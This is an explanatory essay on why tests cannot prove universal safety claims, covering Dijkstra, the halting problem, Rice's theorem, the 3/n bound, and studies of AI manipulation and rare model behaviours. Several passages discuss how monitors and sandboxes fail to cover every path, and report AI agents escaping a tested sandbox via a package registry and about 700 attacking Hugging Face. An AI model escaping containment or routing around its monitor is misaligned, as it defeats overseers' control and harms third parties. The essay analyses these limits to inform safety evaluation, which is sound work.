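# Proving a Property of a System and Testing It on Inputs

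## Checking one case, sampling many cases and covering every case

Testing and proof are two ways of finding out whether a system behaves as it should. Testing a system means running it on a chosen input and checking the result. Proving a property of the system means giving a mathematical argument that the property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Programmers and chip designers use both methods, while people who assess AI systems rely mostly on tests.

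The difference is easiest to see away from computers. Take a person whom somebody suspects of manipulating others, and ask:

1. Did this person manipulate that listener in this conversation?
2. How often does the person manipulate in conversations of this kind?
3. Will the person never manipulate anyone?

Whether the person manipulated that listener is a question about a single event. It may be hard to answer, since people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, but the evidence is limited and mostly in one place: a transcript, the listener's account, and perhaps something the speaker wrote beforehand. To find out how often the person manipulates, somebody has to collect many conversations, judge each one separately, and divide the number of manipulative ones by the total. The resulting rate holds for conversations like the ones collected, so a rate measured in job interviews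 may be a poor guide to the same person's conduct in a divorce.

The claim that the person will never manipulate anyone covers every conversation the person could have, with any listener, on any subject, under any pressure. Most of those conversations will never take place, so transcripts alone cannot establish the claim. Establishing it requires a reason, based on how the person works, why manipulation cannot occur. In computing terms, the three tasks are checking one run, estimating a rate from a sample, and establishing a universal claim, which is a claim that something holds for every input in a stated set.

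*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines whether an AI model used manipulative tactics in a given reply and how often it did so. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a topic in chats with members of the public. For the chats about public policy, a language model checked each response for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency, and the researchers compared its labels with those of human annotators. They then calculated the share of all responses that contained at least one cue. This was 30.3% when the instructions told the model to use the cues, and 8.8% when the instructions gave it a covert goal, did not mention the cues and told it not to deceive.

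Those two rates for the same model are both correct, because each applies to the circumstances stated for it. The rates rose when simulated participants replaced real ones. Even a rate of zero would not have shown that the model never uses such cues in other conversations.

### The vocabulary

From here on, the *system* is whatever is being examined, such as a person, a sorting routine or a chatbot. An *input* is everything the system receives in one run. For a calculator, that means two numbers and an operation; for a chatbot, it means the whole conversation, including hidden instructions. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same conversation can produce different replies. If we count the random draws as part of the input, each input gives exactly one run.

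A *property* is a statement about the system's behaviour that is either true or false of each run, such as "it never crashes" or "no reply contains a false promise". Choosing the property takes some care, because an ordinary word like "manipulation" can refer to more than one. Akbulut and colleagues measured whether the model used manipulative cues, and separately whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour afterwards. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict these changes, so a result about one does not carry over to the other.

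A *specification* is a property written precisely enough for a machine to check. "The output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order" is nearly precise enough. "Does not manipulate" is far too vague, and a list of eight cues with definitions and examples makes it more precise, but still not enough for a machine to check. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes the specification from the implementation (the program that runs) and from the reality that people care about. It treats the gaps between them as a substantial difficulty for all formal methods.

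A *test* runs the system on one chosen input and checks whether the property holds. A *proof* is a finite chain of reasoning that ends in the claim, where every step follows by fixed rules from what came before. A *counterexample* is an input on which the property fails.

Logic has a symbol for each of the two kinds of claim at issue. Write P(x) for "the property holds when the system runs on input x", and ¬ for "not":

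- ∃x ¬P(x): there exists an input x on which the property fails.
- ∀x P(x): for all inputs x, the property holds.

Exactly one of these two lines is true of any given system, property and set of inputs. The programmer Alperen Keles distinguishes verification from testing in the same way: verification makes "forall" claims, and testing makes "exists" claims. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) also objects to the bare phrase "formally verified software", because a for-all claim means little until its author has said which properties of which system the proof covers. For example, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Keles describes the property as freedom from crashes, a specific P that leaves open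 whether the libraries compute the right answers.

### How many inputs there are

A for-all claim needs no special method when there are few enough inputs to test every one. An input of 8 bits, meaning eight zeros or ones, has 2⁸ = 256 possible values, so 256 tests cover them all. Each further bit doubles the count. A 64-bit input, the size of an ordinary whole number in a modern computer, has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 584 years.

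A million machines working in parallel would get through those in about five hours, so checking every 64-bit input is feasible with enough machines. But a function that takes two such numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the same million machines would need around 10¹⁶ years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. The number of possible conversations is far larger, since a vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if just one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain.

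The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this argument about a real piece of hardware. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered the circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers in a computer at his university. It could face 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, each taking some tens of microseconds, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. (At a billion a second it would take about seven months. What counts as too many depends partly on the year.)

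Dijkstra also pointed out that the multiplier would perform almost none of its possible multiplications over its working life. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform, so its users have to require that every possible multiplication be correct. A listener about to confide in the person from the opening example is in much the same position, because nobody has examined their conversation yet.

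Dijkstra ended that discussion with a corollary that programmers still quote: program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ..." The notes are dated August 1969, and the second edition of the university report that contains them is from April 1970. The same sentence appears in *Structured programming*, a shorter text by Dijkstra also dated August 1969. There it comes right after his reason for it, which is that a program has too many different inputs to demonstrate by sampling that it is correct.

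The remark is too strong if taken literally. Hillel Wayne, who writes about software methods, goes through the exceptions in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a small finite set of inputs, testing all of them shows that it has no bugs. One can also narrow the claim until the tests cover it. A function may accept infinitely many dates, but the claim that it works for any date within 10,000 years of today covers only about 7.3 million, which would take well under a second to test at the rate above.

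Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, a paper on the logic of software security, explain that a complete check of this sort counts as a proof because the person checking knows that the list of cases is complete. That knowledge comes from counting the inputs, not from running the tests. Kang and Kim add that such a check rarely helps with a whole computer. A machine with n bits of memory has a finite number of states, at most 2ⁿ, but n runs into the billions and nobody can go through them all.

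Dijkstra's own argument also applied only when the examiner treats a mechanism as a black box, seeing its inputs and outputs but not its workings. He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead, which is how a proof can cover inputs that nobody has run.

### What 10,000 clean tests support

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 tests on a chatbot, looking for manipulation, and every one comes back clean. Four different claims tend to get attached to such a result:

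- The testers saw no failure.
- The system passed the suite (the fixed collection of tests).
- Failures will be rare in use.
- Failure is impossible.

The record of the run shows that the testers saw no failure. It covers only past behavior, and it depends on the testers as well as the system. When a language model judges the replies, as it did for Akbulut and colleagues, any manipulative reply it misses is recorded as non-manipulative.

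"The system passed the suite" is a slightly stronger claim. It presupposes that the checks were right, and readers usually infer that the system would pass again. That inference is safe for a calculator, but a chatbot can handle a question well on one attempt and badly on the next. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, counts inconsistency on the same question as a separate source of variation in the results of benchmarks, which are standard suites for comparing systems. In its example, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both a task about the validity of logical statements and a task about simple tables of data, but their answers to the same question varied more between attempts on the logic task.

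The claim that failures will be rare in use is about inputs outside the test suite, so it needs some link between the suite's inputs and those the system will meet in use. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because the benchmark's questions are only a selection from that universe. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

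Even generalized accuracy covers only questions *similar* to the benchmark's, and real users may ask different ones. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to NIST from researchers at Princeton, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 AI models. Its preliminary findings fit a growing number of field reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their performance in deployment. In the manipulation study, the model's effect on participants in India differed significantly from its effect on those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a suite run only in the UK would have been a weak basis for a claim about India. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own account of the study, cautions that behaviour in a controlled lab setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

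If the evaluator draws the 10,000 inputs from the same distribution as real use, statistics can turn the clean run into an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit will be small, but not zero. Suppose a chatbot manipulates the user in one conversation out of a million. A run of 10,000 such tests would find no manipulation about 99% of the time, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce around ten manipulative ones.

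"Failure is impossible" is a claim about every input, so a clean run on 10,000 inputs does not establish it unless those are all the inputs there are. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment in which it ran a group of AI agents in July 2026. Kang and Kim recount that the agents escaped by chaining together previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The test reports on that environment may all have been accurate, but no test had covered those vulnerabilities.

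## Why one failure refutes a universal claim and no number of passes proves it

One manipulative conversation refutes the claim that a person never manipulates anyone, but no number of honest conversations proves it. The same asymmetry holds for computer programs, where its premises can be stated exactly. It also goes further for programs, because no single method, even one that reads the code, can recognise every program that will never fail.

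### Two kinds of statement

The argument starts from a check that always finishes. Kang and Kim use a relation, written here as Viol(A, x, s), that holds when program A, running on input x, has done the forbidden thing within its first s steps. Anyone can check whether it holds for a given A, x and s by running A on x for s steps. Some programs never stop, so without a step limit the check might run forever.

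With the step count included, the "exists" and "for all" claims from the previous section become:

- ∃x ∃s Viol(A, x, s): there are an input x and a number of steps s at which A has done the forbidden thing. In short, A is unsafe.
- ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(A, x, s): for every input x and every number of steps s, A has not done it. In short, A is safe.

Logicians call "A is unsafe" a Σ1 ("sigma one") statement and "A is safe" a Π1 ("pi one") statement. The letters come from an older notation that wrote "there exists" as a sum and "for all" as a product. The 1 means the statement has only one block of these phrases, all of the same kind, in front of a check that always finishes.

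The asymmetry then takes four steps:

1. If A is unsafe, some particular pair (x, s) makes Viol true. That pair is a *witness*: a finite piece of evidence that anybody can recheck by rerunning the program.
2. "A is safe" is the exact negation of "A is unsafe", so the same pair refutes the claim that A is safe.
3. A passed test establishes ¬Viol(A, x, s) for one pair and leaves the other pairs open.
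4. For any finite list of tests, there is a program that passes all of them and fails elsewhere. It can simply carry the list of test inputs in its code, behave well on those and misbehave on the rest. A safe program would produce the same test results, so the results cannot tell the two apart.

The problem also arises with programs that, unlike the one in step 4, aren't designed to cheat. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers in order from 4 upward and "opens the safe" (the paper's stand-in for any forbidden act) if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. It passed every test Pérez-Acle ran, the longest of which took a million steps and covered every even number up to 2,000,004. A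 comparison program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

One failure refutes a claim only if somebody can recognise it as a failure. This is possible for a *safety property*, which says that a specified bad event never happens, because a violation occurs at a definite point in a run. But no finite record can show a violation of a rule like "every customer eventually gets an answer", because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. An answer today also doesn't guarantee that the next customer will get one. Pérez-Acle proves that no system of checkable evidence can confirm all violations of this kind of rule, and none can confirm all compliant programs.

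### The halting problem

No method can produce a proof of safety for every safe program, even though a proof is a finite object too. This follows from a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. In its modern form, the result concerns the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

If a program stops, running it proves that it stops. The difficulty is with programs that run forever. Suppose somebody had written a program D that always determines correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. Then anyone could write another program, G, that takes a program's code as input and uses D to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own code. G then loops forever if D answers "stops", and stops if D answers "runs forever".

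When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if D predicts that it will stop, and it stops if D predicts that it will run forever. D is wrong either way, so no such D can exist. Computer scientists call a question like this *undecidable*, meaning that no single program can answer it correctly in every case.

No method can eventually confirm every program that runs forever, even if it is allowed to give no answer for programs that stop. Running a program confirms that it stops, if it does. If the other method existed, somebody could alternate between steps of the two until one gave a result. One always would, so the combination would be the impossible D.

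### From halting to safety

To carry this over to safety, take any program M and any input w, and write a new program B with two instructions:

1. Simulate M on w internally, without touching anything outside.
2. If the simulation finishes, do the forbidden thing.

B is unsafe exactly when M stops on w, because only then does B reach its second instruction. Running a perfect safety checker on B would therefore reveal whether M stops on w. Since M and w could be any program and any input, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A method that eventually certified every safe program would eventually confirm every case in which a program runs forever, which is also impossible.

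*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction with harm to humans as the forbidden outcome. Kang and Kim use it for escapes from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) and state two conditions. At least one program must be able to commit the violation, since otherwise every program is safe and the question is trivial. The simulation must also not cause a violation itself or prevent the one that comes after it.

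Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises the point to what programs compute. Call a property of programs *non-trivial* if some programs have it and some lack it. The theorem says that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of input-output behaviour. The standard proof, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reproduces, uses the same trick. Suppose that a program which never returns anything lacks the property, and pick a program Q that has it. Build a program that first simulates M on w and then, if the simulation finishes, behaves exactly like Q. The new program has the property if M stops and lacks it if M runs forever, so deciding the property would decide halting. (If the program that never returns anything has the property,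 pick a Q that lacks it.)

The theorem covers behaviour only. Whether a program's text is shorter than 100 lines is easy to decide for every program.

### What undecidability leaves open

Undecidability limits procedures that have to work for every program, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It also draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A proof about one program can use that program's structure, usually through an invariant, which is a fact that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

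A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a false claim, and *complete* if it can approve every true claim of the kind it handles. For safety claims about all programs, no verifier is both. Most practical verifiers keep soundness and give up completeness. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the core of an operating system, accepts only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some that are harmless.

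No improvement to such a verifier will let it approve every harmless program. Pérez-Acle shows how to write, for any sound verifier, a harmless program that it will not approve and that is only slightly longer than the verifier's own code. The program searches for a certificate from the verifier saying that the program is harmless, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound verifier cannot issue that certificate, because the program would then find it and open the safe, making the certificate false. So the program searches forever and never opens the safe.

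Programs like this seem to be rare unless somebody sets out to write one. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs are not much like real software, so these percentages should not be applied to it, but they suggest that the theorem's hard cases are mostly written by adversaries.

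It therefore matters who supplied the program. AI safety researchers disagree about whether checking work is generally easier than producing it, as it is with a sudoku. The halting problem looks like a counterexample, because anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can verify stopping for every program. The natural reply is that a customer can send back code that is too obscure to assess and ask for something plainer.

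That works as long as the supplier wants the customer to understand the code. A hostile supplier can look for a program that seems straightforward but isn't, so the customer needs a check that works on any program the supplier might submit. The claim that a check does this is itself universal.

Optimists point out that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it, so one AI system could usefully hunt for flaws in another's work. The claim that a flaw exists is a Σ1 statement, and the flaw itself is the witness that proves it. But repairing flaws one by one never proves that none are left.

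### Better guesses about where to look

An AI model that has learned from every known software attack will find bad inputs much faster than blind trial and error. But if it finds none, that doesn't prove that none exist, because the system could still fail on an input the model didn't try.

Kang and Kim prove that no stopping rule for testing is reliable across all programs. In their setup, a *proposer* suggests inputs in some order, a checker runs the program on each, and a stopping rule determines when to stop. The procedure returns "unsafe" at the first violation and "nothing found" if the budget runs out. An "unsafe" result is always correct, but the procedure returns "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, no matter how good the proposer or how large the budget.

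If a search with a limited budget treats "nothing found" as "safe", it will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, somebody could list them in a table and have the procedure check the table first, answering "unsafe" for any program in it. The amended procedure would be right about every program, which is impossible because safety is undecidable. This argument applies to any proposer that is a program and always suggests another input. A better proposer suggests promising inputs earlier, so it finds more failures within the same budget. Removing the budget does not solve the problem, because the search then runs forever on a safe program, and an observer can't distinguish this from a search on an unsafe program whose flaw has not turned up yet.

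"Infinitely many" does not mean "most", and the theorem gives no error rate. Testing can also still prove a particular program safe when enough is known about it. If somebody can show that any failure must appear among the first million inputs, then testing all of them and finding no failure proves the program safe. Without such a bound, a capable attacker's failure to find a counterexample is evidence that the program is safe, but it is not conclusive.

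Mathematicians use the same kind of search, and it suits them. OpenAI gave an internal model roughly four thousand mathematical problems and in October 2026 published about 720 manuscripts. Many came with proofs written for Lean, a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a formal proof. "This theorem has a proof" is a Σ1 statement, so one success is enough, and a failed search wastes only computing time. Kang and Kim contrast this with security, where the defender wants the Π1 statement and relies on it before it is proved. The defenders of OpenAI's test environment needed it to have no way out, because a single one was enough for the agents that escaped in July.

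### Finite memory and monitors

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting theorem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Running a program for that long would therefore show whether it ever misbehaves.

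In practice, going through every state would take too long. Even 300 bits, fewer than 40 bytes, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Even a clever checker can't always reach the answer without running the program for so long. Pérez-Acle considers checkers that must say whether a program will open the safe within T steps, and builds a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers early, the program still has time to do this. So a checker that is never wrong and never abstains must run for roughly T steps on some programs, which for a machine with n bits means on the order of 2ⁿ steps. Pérez-Acle ran eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, at eight different values of T. The checker that simulated the program for all T steps was right every time, and the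 other seven were wrong every time.

This bound does not apply to a checker that may abstain or to a proof about one particular program. A real system has finitely many states, but nobody can go through them one at a time, so Kang and Kim treat its safety as a Π1 statement.

Another proposal is to use a *monitor*, which sits between a program and the outside world, looks at each action as the program attempts it, and blocks the forbidden ones. Nobody then has to predict what the program will do. Kang and Kim answer that a monitor blocks only what passes through it. The program stays contained only if every path to the outside goes through the monitor, which is also a universal claim. If somebody can list all the paths, they can check them one by one, provided that the list matches the system as deployed. In July 2026, the path that OpenAI's monitor did not cover was the package registry,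 which supplied the test environment with software.

Similarly, a chaperone who reads all the letters of a person suspected of manipulation can stop a manipulative letter if they recognise it, but can't stop manipulation over the telephone.

Monitoring still seems worthwhile in many cases because it replaces a claim about an unknown program with a claim about the monitor, which engineers can design to make proofs about it possible.

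### Impossibility theorems about AI

Several papers draw strong conclusions about AI. Their mathematics relies mostly on the theorems above, so the conclusions depend on what the papers assume about the AI system or its verifier.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will harm people. They assume that it can run any program and that it can take harmful actions. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can sort all programs and inputs into harmful and harmless. CSER replies that engineers could build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That restriction would limit what the AI could do, since AI agents now routinely write and run code.

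If a machine will run any program it receives, and those programs can take a harmful action, then the claim that the machine never does harm is false, not undecidable, because one harmful program refutes it. If the programs cannot take the harmful action, the machine's ability to run any of them doesn't prevent a proof of safety. For example, an interpreter whose programs can only do arithmetic is safe in this sense, although nobody can predict which of those programs will stop.

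*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. It reports a 2026 result by Agarwal about deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on all its inputs. The question is undecidable for architectures that can run any program. It is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

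Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar result for AI systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions on the rewriting process, no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether its next change to itself will preserve a safety property. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays as safe as it was". Like Rice's theorem, the result is about all systems at once, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that the theorem no longer applies if designers restrict the system to a small set of permitted changes that do not break the property.

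Another theorem in the paper shows that a verifier that examines finitely many behaviours can always be fooled by a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs examined. This is correct, and it amounts to step 4 of the asymmetry. But the paper wrongly treats every verifier that finishes in finite time as one of this kind. If a program contains no instruction for opening the safe, a verifier that reads the code can establish that the safe stays shut on every input, without running the program. The paper's conclusion that no AI can be both fully general and certifiably safe is therefore stronger than its theorems support.

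*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that an AI system used as a verifier cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) all at once, under strict definitions of those terms. The system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI only if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve. The proof uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will stop, and loops forever if the answer is yes. A safe system cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. A person who assumes the system is safe can prove this, but the system cannot give the correct answer, so it is not an AGI.

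The theorem holds, but under its definition of AGI, failing this one puzzle is enough to disqualify a system. The puzzle is also built for that particular system, so a second AI system that accepts the first one's safety could solve it. The two researchers say the result does not apply to looser definitions of safety and trust.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves a limit that applies even to a single case, meaning one input, one output and one policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan shows that, once n is large enough, a sound formal system cannot prove the combined statement "this case complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n" for any case. If it could, a program shorter than n could search through the proofs for such a statement and print the case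 it mentions, so the case's complexity would not be greater than n.

Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, but that does not follow. The only obstacle is proving that a case has high complexity, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be impossible beyond a threshold. A verifier does not need to prove that a case is complex, only that it complies. For example, if the policy is that an output must begin with a 0, half of all possible outputs comply, including some of arbitrarily high complexity, and a verifier can check any of them by reading one digit.

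## What a run of passed tests establishes

A run of passed tests cannot prove that a system never fails, but it limits how often the system is likely to fail. An evaluator who has seen 10,000 passes and no failures can safely rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. This limit follows from elementary probability and requires no knowledge of how the system works. But it depends on how the tests relate to real use, and most problems with this reasoning come from that dependence.

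### The 3/n bound

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that the system violates the property on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The system passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ if their inputs are drawn independently from that distribution.

This probability shrinks quickly as p grows. A system that fails one time in a thousand would get through 10,000 tests without a failure about once in 22,000 attempts, so an evaluator who has just seen a clean run can dismiss that failure rate. As noted earlier, a system that fails one time in a million would almost always get through, so that rate stays on the table. By convention, evaluators dismiss every rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

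p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is very close to 1 − 3/n for large n. The bound is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tests | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures per day the bound allows in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
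| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

The figure of 30,000 failures a day is an upper bound. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 clean tests are not enough to distinguish a perfect chatbot from one that manipulates 5,000 people a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the evaluator needs 300 million clean tests, or three days of traffic. In general, limiting the expected failures in the next N uses to one takes about 3N clean tests.

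The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing. If a laboratory builds 1,000 systems that each fail one time in a thousand, and runs 3,000 tests on each, about 50 will pass every test by luck, though they are no better than the other 950. A developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one that does best on a fixed test suite also risks mistaking luck for quality, though to a lesser degree.

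If one test in the run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Developers usually fix the fault and continue, but the repaired system is a new system, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Tests made by wording each of 100 questions in 100 ways are not, because a chatbot that handles one wording of a question well will probably handle the others well. Passing all 10,000 may then support a bound on the failure rate closer to 3/100 than to 3/10,000.

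### Very high reliability

The bound becomes a serious obstacle where even very rare failures are unacceptable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through the arithmetic for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. Such systems typically had to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours.

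A limit of 10⁻⁹ on the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight means that the system should run for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before it fails. One copy on a test bench would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies. A run without failures would have to last about three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit.

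Developers can also try to predict a program's failure rate from how it improves with repair. They test the program until it fails, repair the fault, test again, and extrapolate from how the failure rate falls with each repair. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.0008 over the first six stages of repair.

But a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 of them in ten hours, so it needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that probability. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because a fault that rare almost never causes a failure. The corresponding times for the other five programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

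Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it roughly an even chance of running for the next 1,000 without failing.

If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before testing, then after n separate tests have all passed, the probability that the next m also pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m = n, this is just over one half. After 10,000 passed tests, the probability of getting through a day of 100 million conversations without a failure is about one in 10,000.

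Everyone starts with some opinion, and an observer who already has good reasons to trust the design can be far more optimistic. But then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

Testing takes less time for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the ten-hour requirement falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They thought this was of little help for the systems they had in mind, because engineers cannot choose how often those systems receive inputs. Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For example, an emergency shutdown system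 that is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000 needs to get through about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which is realistic if the simulator is fast.

AI models are also easier to test in bulk than flight computers were, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Judging the replies is more likely to be the bottleneck for a chatbot. Showing that it manipulates in at most one conversation in a billion would take three billion conversations, and a person or another model would have to judge every one correctly.

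### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas because the event that matters most, a death, is easy to recognise and very rare per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the bound to them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that driverless cars are modestly safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

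In 2016 this looked like a reason to doubt that test driving could settle the matter before the cars went on sale. Companies have since put the cars on the road and accumulated the miles while carrying paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. Its fleet has grown since then, so the total may now have passed 275 million.

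Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would have supported an upper bound no lower than 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Over those miles, Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An evaluator can establish a difference that large without a clean record. It seems reasonable to expect that a car which causes far fewer serious injuries also causes fewer deaths, but this is an inference about how crashes work, and the mileage alone does not prove it.

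These miles were driven in the cities where Waymo operates, so they are weaker evidence about snow or mountain roads. Waymo also updated its software many times during these miles, so the total combines the records of many different systems. Adding them up makes sense only if each update left the car at least as safe as before.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The 3/n bound uses only the fact that each test passed. This wastes information, because a chatbot that picks its words partly at random can narrowly pass a test, meaning that it had a substantial chance of failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these narrow passes to predict failures that have not happened yet.

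The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that the model's reply to it will show some unwanted behaviour. A query here is the text the model receives, without the random draws used to generate the reply. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look harmless in a single test. But if users send 10,000 different such queries, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To measure the elicitation probability, a tester can sample many replies to the same query and count the bad ones. When the bad reply is a particular piece of text, computing its probability directly from the model takes less computation.

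The forecast concerns the worst queries. Jones and colleagues rank the test queries by elicitation probability and compare the threshold for the worst one in 100 with the threshold for the worst one in 1,000, and so on. They find that the logarithms of these thresholds tend to shrink by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, it will be 4.5 for the worst query in 10,000, about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000, and about 2.5 for the worst in a million. The model would then give a bad reply to that last query about once in 340 attempts, although no query in the original 1,000 had a probability above 10⁻⁶.

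The researchers give each query a score ψ = −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. The highest scores rise in a straight line with log n, and the researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel shape, produces this pattern.

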